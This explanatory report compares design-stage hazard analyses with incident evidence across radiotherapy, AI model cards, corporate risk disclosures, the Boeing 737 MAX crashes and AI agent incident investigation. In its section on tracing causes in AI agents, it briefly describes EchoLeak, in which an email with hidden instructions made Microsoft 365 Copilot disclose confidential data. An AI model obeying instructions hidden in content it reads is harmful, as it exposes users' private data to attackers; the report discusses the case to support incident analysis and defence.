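The lung radiotherapy study shows a clear sign of this effect. Five failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 foreseen reports, but none of the five was among the eight with the highest RPNs. The detectability scores help explain the mismatch. The five had scores from 2 to 4, meaning that staff would probably notice them. The three failure modes at the top of the ranking, including overriding a failed dose check, all scored 10, meaning that they were very hard to notice. Staff can't report errors they don't notice, so even a perfect ranking would disagree with the reports. Doctors also filed none of the 38 reports themselves, so some errors that only a doctor would recognize are probably missing.

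Severe hazards that a team foresees and a hospital prevents are also missing from the incident reports. The lung team rated treating the wrong patient at the maximum severity of 10, and the center guards against it with a two-stage identity check and imaging. None of the 38 reports described anything so serious, so that entry adds nothing to the 66%, though it may be the most valuable on the list. The reports also can't confirm that the checks work well. By the rule of three, if 750 patients were treated without such an error, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 250. In Yang and colleagues' study, 43 of the 63 failure modes had no matching report, and the reports can't show which of these were imaginary, which were rare, and which the hospital had under control.

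Deciding what counts as a match takes judgment. When two members of Potts's team first compared the workshop lists independently, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Vague entries also match more easily. An entry that said only "treatment goes wrong" would match every report but be of no use. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team listed "planner produces undeliverable plan" as one failure mode, though it could have several causes.

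The problems described so far could make the teams look either better or worse than they were, but the timing probably makes them look better. All three processes were already in use, and Shebl's and Yang's studies used reports of past events, which the teams may have remembered. Gilmore, who acted as facilitator, drew up the first list of failure modes partly from old risk assessments. None of the studies measured how well a team foresees later incidents in a new system, and a team with no experience of the process in use would probably do worse.

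The studies are best read as evidence that a competent team can overlook a common type of failure. The figure of three in five may not hold for other systems. Staff reports can also correct an FMEA's estimates of how often failures occur. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) reports how a hospital in Erlangen, Germany, linked staff reports to its FMEA, which a later section describes.

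### Sixty-two radiotherapy studies

A larger review, *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025), gathered 62 design analyses of X-ray radiotherapy, including Yang's and Gilmore's. It did not calculate how many incidents the analyses foresaw, so it does not test the three hit rates. It does confirm that lists vary greatly, with FMEAs of radiosurgery alone ranging from 99 to 409 failure modes. Differences in equipment, scope and level of detail explain some of this variation. The reviewers warn that a coarse list can overlook a danger as small as a wrong keystroke, as in the Therac-25 accidents.

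They also collected 579 high-risk failure modes in the treatment of patients and counted about 317 distinct ones. Six came up 15 times or more, including errors in prescribing the dose and in identifying the patient. Teams evidently agree on some central hazards and differ on many others, though this may be partly because a hazard can be serious at one hospital and well controlled at another.

Many of the studies published only some of their failure modes, often just those with the highest scores. Nobody outside the hospital can check a partial list against later incidents, because an incident missing from it may have been on the full list. The review therefore recommends publishing the whole analysis. Only one of the 62 studies was about a deliberate attack, which involved ransomware, so the radiotherapy studies are weak evidence of how well analysts foresee fraud or misuse.

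### Developers' warnings and AI incidents

The nearest AI comparison uses model cards, the documents developers write to describe a model and its limitations. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 of them from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and developers had left the default template unfilled in 52,983 of those. About 2% of all the cards contained any real information about risk, and much of that was copied from other cards.

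The researchers used a language model to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories. They then compared each category's share with its share of the 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which came from published research and industry frameworks, and of 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Model cards | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 40% (with the next row) | 27% |
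| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (see above) | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limitations, which together made up about half the incidents. They seldom mentioned malicious use, although it accounted for more than a fifth. Researchers paid more attention to misuse, but effects on jobs, inequality and the environment took up a far larger share of their writing than of the incidents. Rao and colleagues consider this emphasis forward-looking, since such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. That defense is fair because news reports favor attention-grabbing cases, a bias that probably also inflates the share of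 deepfake fraud.

The hospital studies matched individual reports to entries on a list, whereas this study compares the proportions of whole collections, so the gap between 4% and 22% is not a miss rate. A developer could devote only one line in 25 to misuse and still foresee every kind that later occurs, or write ten lines about bias and miss the bias that matters. The model card shares also include copies, so a paragraph from one popular model's card can be counted thousands of times.

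Even a carefully written model card is a weak substitute for a hazard analysis, because it describes a model that other people will build into systems its developer has never seen. The card for the model inside the refund agent might list errors and bias as risks, but not the gaps in the retailer's refund limit and weekend staffing. Many entries are also too vague to act on. One card for a video-generating model lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which could mean a fraudulent video call or an ordinary film.

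Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that they have found every significant risk. Model cards support this, but the hospital teams used a systematic method and still could not have been certain.

### Warnings that came before the incident

A newer study by Allmendinger and colleagues, who also merged the three incident databases, avoids the problem of hindsight by checking whether companies had warned investors of a type of harm before it occurred. They took 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the SEC and sorted both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk. In 852 cases (45%), a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk. In 950 (50%), no company involved had disclosed it either before the incident or in its next regular filing.

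Companies had warned of 62% of system failures but only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. To test whether differences between companies explained this gap, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. The shuffled rates were 54% and 29%, so differences between companies explain less than half of the gap. The rest probably reflects the filings' focus on investors, since a company may foresee a harm to the public but leave it out because it expects no lawsuit. The 45% therefore measures what companies disclosed, and their internal hazard analyses could have foreseen more incidents.

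The matching was also generous, as almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about all of the company's AI, which would be of little use to an engineer. The share of incidents that companies never disclosed falls from 50% to 42% when seven broad categories replace the 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. The share never disclosed also fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies have lengthened their lists since ChatGPT appeared, and longer lists match more incidents even if no one has become better at foreseeing them.

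For 93% of its incidents, Tesla had already warned of that type of incident, because its filings covered driver-assistance accidents before most of those crashes happened. Companies that supplied the AI system had disclosed the type in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only used someone else's system.

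## What did each method miss in the Boeing 737 MAX?

Aviation has better evidence from both incidents and design analysis than hospitals or AI companies do. Investigators examine every airliner crash, airlines log every flight, and manufacturers must analyze a new design before it carries passengers. Nevertheless, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing's design analysis had underestimated the hazard. After the first crash, the US regulator made its own estimate of the risk and let the aircraft keep flying.

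### How aviation connects the two methods

Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before passing on a report, and the FAA generally doesn't punish people for unintentional mistakes they report promptly. These protections remove some of the same fear that stops AI companies from writing down what went wrong. Like the AI databases, these voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

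US law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about certain malfunctions and defects. According to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020), specialists then judge how urgent the problem is, look for its causes and, where appropriate, calculate the risk to a single aircraft and to the whole fleet. A review board then considers the remedy. The FAA can make the remedy compulsory through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to change an aircraft or the way crews operate it.

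Before an aircraft enters service, the evidence about its safety comes from its design. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, usually with FMEAs and fault trees, and rates each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be. For a catastrophic hazard, the target is no more than one failure in a billion hours. Nobody can test a new aircraft for that long, so the regulator has to accept the analysis and then watch for incidents that contradict it. The analysis also helps investigators after an accident, because it records what the designers expected each part and each pilot to do.

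### One sensor and a rating of "major"

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, the engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

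MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down. According to the FAA, MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so one push could last about nine seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS would push again five seconds after they let go of the switch, and it would keep doing so as long as the sensor showed a steep angle.

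Boeing's engineers considered unintended activation. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. accident investigator, reports that they rated it "major", two steps below "catastrophic". They assumed pilots would notice the movement at once, counter it with the control column and trim switch, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting power to the stabilizer's motor. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

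Boeing also ran simulator tests, in which engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it and watched how pilots responded. The tests did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have caused other problems besides setting off MCAS. On both flights that crashed, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. Those crews had to work out which of several problems to deal with first, while the pilots in the simulator had only one.

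The sensor was therefore a common cause, like the false summary that could fool both the retailer's fraud filter and its employee. The pilots were the safeguard against MCAS, but the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also made it harder for them to respond correctly. Boeing had tested how pilots cope when the stabilizer moves by itself, but not when their instruments are also giving false warnings.

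The hospital teams in the previous section missed omitted doses because nobody had put them on the list. At Boeing, people had written down most of the danger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the work of the committee's Democratic staff and is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents:

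- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no sign that it had told the FAA.
- In June 2016 an internal email noted that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. The writer otherwise saw no safety issue.
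- In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that its engineers had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure but had not analyzed it, relying on "engineering judgment". They had also considered repeated activation no worse than a single one.

During development, Boeing also extended MCAS to low speeds, where it moves the stabilizer farthest. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator and the hazard rating stayed at "major", but the engineers did not redo their analysis of single and multiple failures. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the pilots who served as the safeguard did not know that the system existed.

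### A near miss on the same aircraft

By late October 2018, the MAX had carried passengers for 17 months without a fatal crash, but this was very weak evidence of safety. The fleet had grown to about 240 aircraft, so if deliveries were fairly even, it had flown for about 170 aircraft-years. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its fatal crash rate was 3 per 170 aircraft-years. At that rate, a fleet of 4,800, the size the FAA used in a later estimate, would have about 85 fatal crashes a year.

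A much better warning came on October 28 and 29, on two consecutive flights of an aircraft flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the first, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain cut the power to the stabilizer motor, restored it, saw the problem return, and cut it again for the rest of the flight. According to the NTSB, the captain then told an engineer about the conflicting speed and altitude readings and a warning light. A different crew flew the next flight, and the sensor gave the same false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots kept countering it, but not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

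The investigation moved quickly. Indonesian investigators recovered the flight data recorder and shared a first analysis with the FAA on November 4. The FAA made a preliminary risk assessment the next day, and on November 7 it issued an emergency directive telling pilots to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure if the nose went down by itself and any of several listed symptoms appeared. The FAA left MCAS out of the directive because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency.

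The FAA had evidence from two flights, one recovery and one crash. It concluded from the recovery that an average crew with no prior awareness of the problem could sort it out, but the crash was equally good evidence that an average crew could not. A near miss shows that a safeguard worked once, and this one failed the next time. With one failure in two flights, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from 1.3% to 98.7%. That range includes almost any rate, but the rate the FAA used a month later was slightly below it.

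### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On December 3, 2018, the FAA estimated how many more crashes to expect if Boeing left MCAS as it was. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which is meant for aircraft already in service. In outline, an analyst estimates how often a fault will occur across the fleet, how often it will end in a crash, and how many people each crash will kill, and multiplies the three. The House committee's account of the MAX analysis gives these inputs:

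| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Fleet | 4,800 aircraft over 30 years |
| Crews that fail to respond properly | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths in each crash | Everyone on board, plus 5 bystanders for every 100 of them |
| Measures in place | The emergency directive, but no change to MCAS |

The FAA's risk assessment of the 737 MAX estimated 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. FAA rules call for at least a directive if the expected number of crashes exceeds 0.02, and this estimate was 770 times that threshold. The FAA had issued its emergency directive almost four weeks earlier, and the 15.4 crashes were the risk that remained after it, although the newspaper presents the directive as a response to the estimate.

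The result works out to an average of one fatal crash every two years, but for a fleet more than ten times as large as the one flying at the time. The committee's staff describe that average as a prediction and find it shocking that the aircraft stayed in service. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If an average of 400 aircraft flew in the eight months until then, and crashes rise in proportion to aircraft and time, the FAA's figures imply 0.03 crashes before the fix, or a 3% chance of one. That makes the decision to keep the aircraft flying easier to understand, although a 3% chance of losing an airliner to a known fault is very high for modern aviation.

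The 3% depended heavily on the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would respond properly. If TARAM simply multiplies its inputs, 15.4 crashes at one per 100 faults means that the FAA expected about 1,540 dangerous sensor faults over the fleet's life. The same number of faults gives very different results with other assumptions about the crews:

| Crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes by July 2019 |
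|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (FAA) | 15 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 2 (the two Lion Air crews) | 770 | 1.4 |

The last row probably overstates the risk for December 2018, because neither Lion Air crew had seen the directive and later crews had. But even if the directive had cut the failure rate from one in two to one in ten, the chance of another crash by July would have been about one in four.

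The FAA could have tested its assumption in a simulator. Supporting a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100 would have taken about 300 crews without a single failure, which was hardly practical, but refuting it would have taken far fewer. If half of all crews fail, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the first five will. A few days of testing ordinary airline crews with a simulated sensor fault would have shown whether the figure was far too low.

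### The assumption that survived the crash

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated the risk again, as it should after an incident. But this incident-based assessment took its most important number from the design. The FAA assumed, as Boeing had in its original rating, that pilots would respond promptly and correctly, even though the crash was evidence against that assumption.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that what the agency had learned about MCAS after the first crash raised no serious red flags, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. In February 2019 the FAA told the committee's leaders that the crash was a "one-off". Boeing delivered almost 150 aircraft between the two crashes.

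On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after takeoff, and MCAS pushed the nose down. This crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor and apparently used them, as the directive required. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The directive had evidently helped the crew find the right switches, but that was not enough to save the aircraft.

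By that day the MAX fleet had flown for about 285 aircraft-years. The FAA's estimate implied about three dangerous sensor faults and 0.03 crashes in that time. Two aircraft had such a fault, and both crashed. These counts are very small, and other crews may have recovered from faults that nobody connected with MCAS. Still, the FAA seems to have estimated the rate of sensor faults reasonably well but greatly overestimated how often crews would recover from them.

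For four months after the Lion Air crash, the FAA attributed it to the crew's response. Satellite tracking data from the Ethiopian flight resembled the Lion Air recorder data, and evidence at the second crash site indicated that MCAS could have been active. This evidence of a likely common cause persuaded the FAA to ground the fleet on March 13, three days after the second crash.

Congress later ordered an independent review of TARAM. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the reviewers, so the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) covers the method in general, but its criticisms closely fit the MAX. Most inputs have no stated uncertainty, and analysts decide for themselves whether to try other values. The reviewers found no apparent mechanism for judging how reliable a crew would be in a particular situation. Analysts assess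 common causes by judgment rather than with numbers. The FAA had only one recognized expert in the method.

The Columbian also interviewed Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, about a different TARAM analysis. Jones had needed the probability that pilots would mishandle a particular failure, so he asked several FAA pilots. Their answers were very different, and he settled on 1 in 100. His account shows how a figure as precise as "15.4 crashes" can depend on a guess, though it does not prove that the MAX figure was produced that way.

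The reviewers also criticized how little TARAM draws on the safety assessments made before certification, and suggested linking it to the fault trees from that stage. For the MAX, this could have helped, because a fault tree that included the sensor would have made it obvious that one faulty part could set off MCAS. But it could also have done harm by carrying over Boeing's assumption about the pilots, which would have gained authority from being in an approved document. The reviewers' call for measured data on crew performance addresses that assumption more directly.

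When Boeing redesigned MCAS, the FAA largely stopped relying on the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. It required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system must not depend on how quickly the crew performs a procedure. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It pushes the nose down only once for each sharp rise in the angle of attack, and never so far that the pilots cannot hold the aircraft with the column alone. The renewed analysis also found a very unlikely fault in the flight control computers that would have required the pilots to respond quickly. The fault played no part in either crash, so studying the two accidents would not have revealed it.

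### Would STPA have caught the problem?

STPA, the search for unsafe control actions, seems well suited to the MAX, because MCAS worked as designed and caused harm by acting on false information. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes an FAA-sponsored evaluation of the method by about 20 specialists from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization, and NASA. The specialists learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety assessments. They saw what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after the analysis, so they could not work backwards from a known accident, as the hospital teams may have done.

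*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, a set of slides by vanHoudt and Thomas, gives examples of what STPA found. One type of system shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust, which is useful in an aborted takeoff but dangerous if the system wrongly registers that the aircraft is on the ground. The slides list three design flaws that could shut down both engines. In one, no part fails, but three systems interact badly when a pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual under certain conditions.

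A system of this type had already shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016, causing only delays. In 2018 it happened again, and the aircraft landed but got stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Mechanics found no broken part. The flaws behind both events matched ones that STPA had identified and the standard assessments had missed.

This is the best evidence in the evaluation, and it is much stronger than a demonstration on paper, but it is not a fair comparison of the methods. STPA had been in use on a system of this kind since 2014, so the organizers had reason to expect it to do well, even if the participants did not. The published findings also describe matches but give no hit rate to compare with the hospitals' three in five. Readers cannot tell how many events STPA missed, or how many of the hazards it listed will never matter.

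There was no blind test for the MAX itself. The specialists discussed the accidents at length and were then asked whether STPA would catch the MAX's automation and human-factors problems more reliably than current practice. According to the slides, 69% said yes, 6% said no and 25% did not answer, which would fit 11, 1 and 4 people out of 16. Some participants could not attend the whole discussion, which may explain part of the 25%.

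Everyone who took part in the 11 to 1 vote already knew which sensor had failed and what the pilots had seen. With that knowledge, almost any systematic method can look as though it would have found the answer. The participants were also people who were available and willing to spend time on STPA, so they may have favored it more than their colleagues did. The lead author, John Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook, and the other author was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA. The specialists' opinion about what current practice overlooks still deserves some weight, because more than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, but it is an opinion about an analysis that nobody carried out before the crashes.

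STPA's advocates have a good argument that it would have exposed the problem. An analyst would have listed "MCAS pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is normal" as an unsafe control action and asked what could cause it. A faulty sensor is an obvious answer. The analyst would then have asked what the pilots would see and believe at that moment, which leads to the shaking column and conflicting instruments that Boeing left out of its simulator tests. An FMEA of the sensor could have identified the same cockpit effects, but only if the team had traced the fault's effects that far.

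STPA would have helped less with Boeing's other mistake, which was judging that pilots would cope. The company's engineers already knew that a sensor could give false data and that MCAS could activate repeatedly. After an STPA, someone would still have had to judge whether pilots could handle this, under the same pressure to finish the aircraft and with the same FAA guidance allowing Boeing to assume they could. A longer list of scenarios would have changed the outcome only if Boeing had then tested how crews handled a sensor failure in a simulator.

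## How do incident reports correct a design analysis?

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA made a new risk estimate but kept the assumption about pilots that the crash had called into question. An incident corrects a design analysis only if someone traces it to the entry or assumption that it contradicts. The work has five steps:

1. Investigate the event.
2. Find the hazard or assumption in the analysis that it bears on.
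3. Add the hazard if it is missing, or change its rating if it is already there.
4. Change a safeguard.
5. Watch whether the change works.

The radiotherapy department in Erlangen has tried out software that ties the steps together.

### The Erlangen loop

Kornek and colleagues describe a radiotherapy department that linked its failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to staff reports in September 2022. The FMEA listed 23 failure modes for the department's standard radiotherapy process. Staff who noticed a problem opened a web page for that step of the treatment, which had a button for each listed failure mode and another for a new issue. They then classed the event as an adverse event, a near miss, or an inconvenience such as a repeated scan.

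Two safety officers investigated the more important reports. They interviewed the people involved, looked for the checks that had failed, and proposed new ones. A third officer, trained in FMEA, compared the reports with the list of failure modes. If nothing on the list matched and the event could have led to unintended radiation, the officer worked back from the event to the failure modes that might have contributed. Staff from several professions then met to review the new entries and their scores. Each accepted entry became a button on the web page, so the next person to see the problem could report it by name.

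Staff filed 304 reports in 15 months, and 133 of them were relevant to the analysis. Most of the others described negligible effects or complaints such as time pressure, which the department discussed elsewhere.

| | Reports | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the original list | 91 | 11 of the 23 listed |
| Matched nothing on the list | 42 | 16 new ones |
| Never reported | 0 | 12 of the 23 listed |

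The new entry with the highest RPN, 320, was a duplicate patient record. If an administrator mistypes a birthday, the search finds no file and the administrator creates a second one. A doctor may then plan treatment without knowing that the patient has had radiation before. Staff reported this seven times, and the department had no standard check that would have caught it. The new entries scored about as high as the old ones, whereas two other hospitals had found that the failures their teams missed were mostly milder. The Erlangen officers chose not to add entries for trivial reports, which may explain the difference.

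The original list covered 68% of the relevant reports, but mostly because of one failure mode. A missing or wrong outline of a healthy organ that the radiation should spare accounted for 68 of the 91 matches. Without it, the list covered only 23 of 65 reports, or 35%. Similarly, the list covered 17 of the 31 relevant near misses, but 14 of those 17 were faulty organ outlines.

### How many reports justify a higher rating?

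Reports can also show that a listed failure happens more often than the experts thought. But one bad month may be chance, and an analyst who runs an ordinary significance test every month will probably get a false alarm eventually. Kornek and colleagues therefore used Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, which allows the analyst to check after every report.

Suppose the retailer's analyst assumed that the payment system would pay a refund twice on six occasions a year, and she now suspects that the true rate is 18. She calculates how probable the record so far would be at each rate and divides the probability at the higher rate by the probability at the lower one. If the events are independent, the ratio after k reports in t months is

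3^k × e^(−t)

Each report triples the ratio, because the higher rate is three times the lower one. Each month that passes multiplies it by about 0.37, because the two rates differ by one report a month. Four reports in two months give 81 × 0.135, or about 11, while one report in two months gives 0.4. The online text *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains that if the lower rate is true, the ratio has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever exceeding 10, however long she keeps looking. She can therefore raise the rating once the ratio passes 10, and she keeps the original rating if the ratio falls low enough.

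In Erlangen, the researchers compared each expert rating with the next step up and accepted a 10% risk of error in either direction. After ten months, the test showed that faulty organ outlines should be rated at least "once a month" instead of "several times a year". *Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments* (Kornek, Menichelli and colleagues, 2023) sets out the department's scale, on which "several times a year" means about three times a year. The new rating therefore stands for four times as many events, although the RPN rose by only a third. Even "once a month" looks low, since 68 reports in 15 months is about one a week, but the procedure moved a rating only one step at a time.

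The department responded with more detailed procedures, better outline templates, and training. The study does not report whether faulty outlines then became less common, so it shows the first four steps of the loop but not the fifth.

None of the other ratings changed, because there were too few reports, with only 23 across the ten other listed failure modes that staff reported. The researchers had also decided never to lower a rating, because a lack of reports has several possible explanations. Some failures may be rare. The experts had expected eight of the twelve unreported failure modes to occur once a year at most, and a failure with a true rate of one a year has a 29% chance of not occurring in 15 months. Other failure modes may be under control, or staff may not be reporting them. The department received 0.6 reports per 1,000 treatment sessions, compared with 1.3 in a study of two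 other cancer centers.

Never lowering a rating is cautious, but overestimates then go uncorrected and keep drawing effort away from worse problems. Kornek and colleagues suggest querying the hospital's records for successes, such as outlines finished on time, which could justify lower ratings as well as higher ones. The retailer can easily do the same because its payment system records every refund, so a search can find double payments whether or not anyone reports them.

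### Tracing causes in an AI agent

The Erlangen officers could interview the people involved in an event. When an AI agent makes a mistake, investigators depend mainly on what the company has recorded. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes into three groups and list the records needed to tell them apart:

- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
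- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, including the task, the tools available, and the information that reaches the agent.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly, or carried out a sound plan wrongly. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

Suppose that four months into the refund agent's second year, a customer complains that a reply to her contained a stranger's address. The analyst pulls the records and finds a cause in each group:

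| Group | What the records show | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The agent's instructions never tell it to check whose order it has found | Add the instruction |
| Contextual factor | The tool log shows that a search by surname returned two customers' orders, with addresses | Let the tool return only orders linked to the sender's email address |
| Cognitive error | The agent's written reasoning treats the two customers as one person | Test the agent on customers who share a surname |

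The design analysis did not include this hazard, and the event also contradicts the unwritten assumption that the agent sees only the orders of the customer it is answering. Restricting the search tool is the most dependable of the three changes because it works however the model behaves.

The analyst next searches the 40,000 replies sent since the start of the year and finds four that contain a stranger's address, though only one customer had complained. That is about 1 in 10,000 replies, or one leak a month. By the rule of three, she should wait for 30,000 clean replies after the change, which will take three months, before calling the hazard fixed.

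Without an agent's records, an investigator can say only that the agent made a mistake. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but the public accounts do not show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognized it as malicious and obeyed anyway. A fix for one of these failures might not stop the other.

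Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep full logs for an initial period, and for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some Anthropic and OpenAI customers had agreements that the companies would store nothing. If the retailer's customer had taken six weeks to complain, a log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

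Even complete records can be hard to use. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) reports that the logs of a long task can run to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and that language models searching them tend to settle on a plausible cause too early. *TRACE* (2026) describes an automated system that found the right cause in 72.7% of cases when tested on 60 records of failed agent sessions. This is useful for drawing up a shortlist of causes, but a company that relied on the system alone when changing its safeguards would often fix the wrong thing. Ordinary logs also show which tools an agent used but not why. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording the agent's intentions and inferences in a standard form as it works. That would make cases easier to compare, though a model's stated reasoning does not always match what produced its answer.

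### Borrowing incidents from other products

A new product has no incidents of its own, so its designers have to decide which incidents from other companies apply to it. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) introduces a program to help them do this. The program draws on 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. OpenAI's GPT-4o describes every product and incident by the same eight attributes, including the type of technology, the field of use, the scale, and the intended users.

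To train the program, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how relevant the incident was to the product in 50,000 incident-product pairs. The program learned from these ratings how much weight to give each shared attribute. A shared type of technology got the most weight (1.18), ahead of a shared field of use (1.06), while a shared way of interacting with users, such as voice, got the least (0.49). The program also uses the similarity between the two descriptions.

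The researchers compared its choices with those of a simpler program that looks only at the similarity of the texts. GPT-4o judged which program's incident was more relevant:

| Test | RiskLens preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 products not used in training | 212 of 246 comparisons | 86.2% |
| 150 products from the following 20 months | 128 of 150 | 85.3% |
| After adding 13 attributes suggested by users | 224 of 245 | 91.4% |

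For an email marketing tool, RiskLens selected a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The simpler program selected one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

The results are less impressive than they look because GPT-4o both supplied the training ratings and judged the tests. A program trained to imitate GPT-4o's relevance ratings should beat one that was not, even if those ratings are wrong. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring. The rise to 91.4% is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the judging criteria along with the attributes. None of the tests shows whether the products later had incidents like the ones RiskLens selected, which is what a designer most wants to know.

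Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, published by the AI Incident Database, argue that searching for incidents by model or supplier name works badly. A popular model collects incidents from many unrelated uses, and the most instructive case may involve a different model. Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the database, instead matches incidents to its clients' AI projects by intended use. For each incident, a language model writes a statement of the system's purpose as someone might have written it before the system went into use. It also summarizes each project in a similar statement, and the software looks for statements with similar meanings.

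Kornilova and colleagues favor continuous matching over a single review before launch, so that a new incident can prompt a client to re-examine a system already in use. They warn that finding no match is not evidence of safety. They give no figures on how often the matches are useful, and Kornilova works for Trustible.

Matching incidents to a system by its intended use makes sense for ordinary errors, but it could miss attacks. If the retailer's analyst searched for systems that handle refunds, the results would include the chatbots that invented refund policies. They would probably not include EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, because Copilot is an office assistant. Yet Copilot and the retailer's system both read emails from strangers and have access to private data. For attacks, the analyst should search by what an attacker can reach.

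### False analogies and the last accident

A past incident can involve a product much like the new one and still be a poor guide to the new product's risks. Tang and colleagues suggest asking which circumstances made the failure possible, whether the new product shares them, and what would prevent the same outcome. If the retailer's agent could quote its refund policy only from a fixed text, the cases of invented policies would reveal little about its risks, even though they involve the same technology and the same kind of customer. The analysis also has to check which failures each safeguard prevents. The €200 limit, for example, does nothing to stop the agent from revealing an address.

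Learning from an incident can also distort an analysis. Leveson (2015) reviews the psychological reasons in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*. People judge an event to be likely if they can easily recall an example, so their estimates tend to follow the news. They find dramatic causes easier to imagine than slow ones, and they often stop looking for causes once they have one explanation.

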